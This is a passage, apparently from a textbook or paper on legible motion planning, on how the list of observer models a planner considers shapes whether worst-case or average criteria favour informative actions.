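A robust plan is robust only to the observers the planner listed. If the planner in the earlier example had listed only observers who ignore the possibility that the agent is pursuing neither goal, the long detour would have won by all three criteria. Adding more values of $\alpha$ to the list would not have changed this, because all those observers would still have chosen between A and B.

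Under the worst-case criterion, listing every conceivable observer can also lead the planner to choose an uninformative action. Suppose an agent going to A wants to be understood, and the planner adds an observer who expects deception to its list. After a step to the left, the literal observer gives A a probability of 0.88, but the suspicious one gives it only 0.02. If the agent goes straight up, both stay at 0.50, so the worst-case criterion favors going straight up. Under the average criterion, stepping left is better if the planner is more than 56% sure that the observer is not suspicious.
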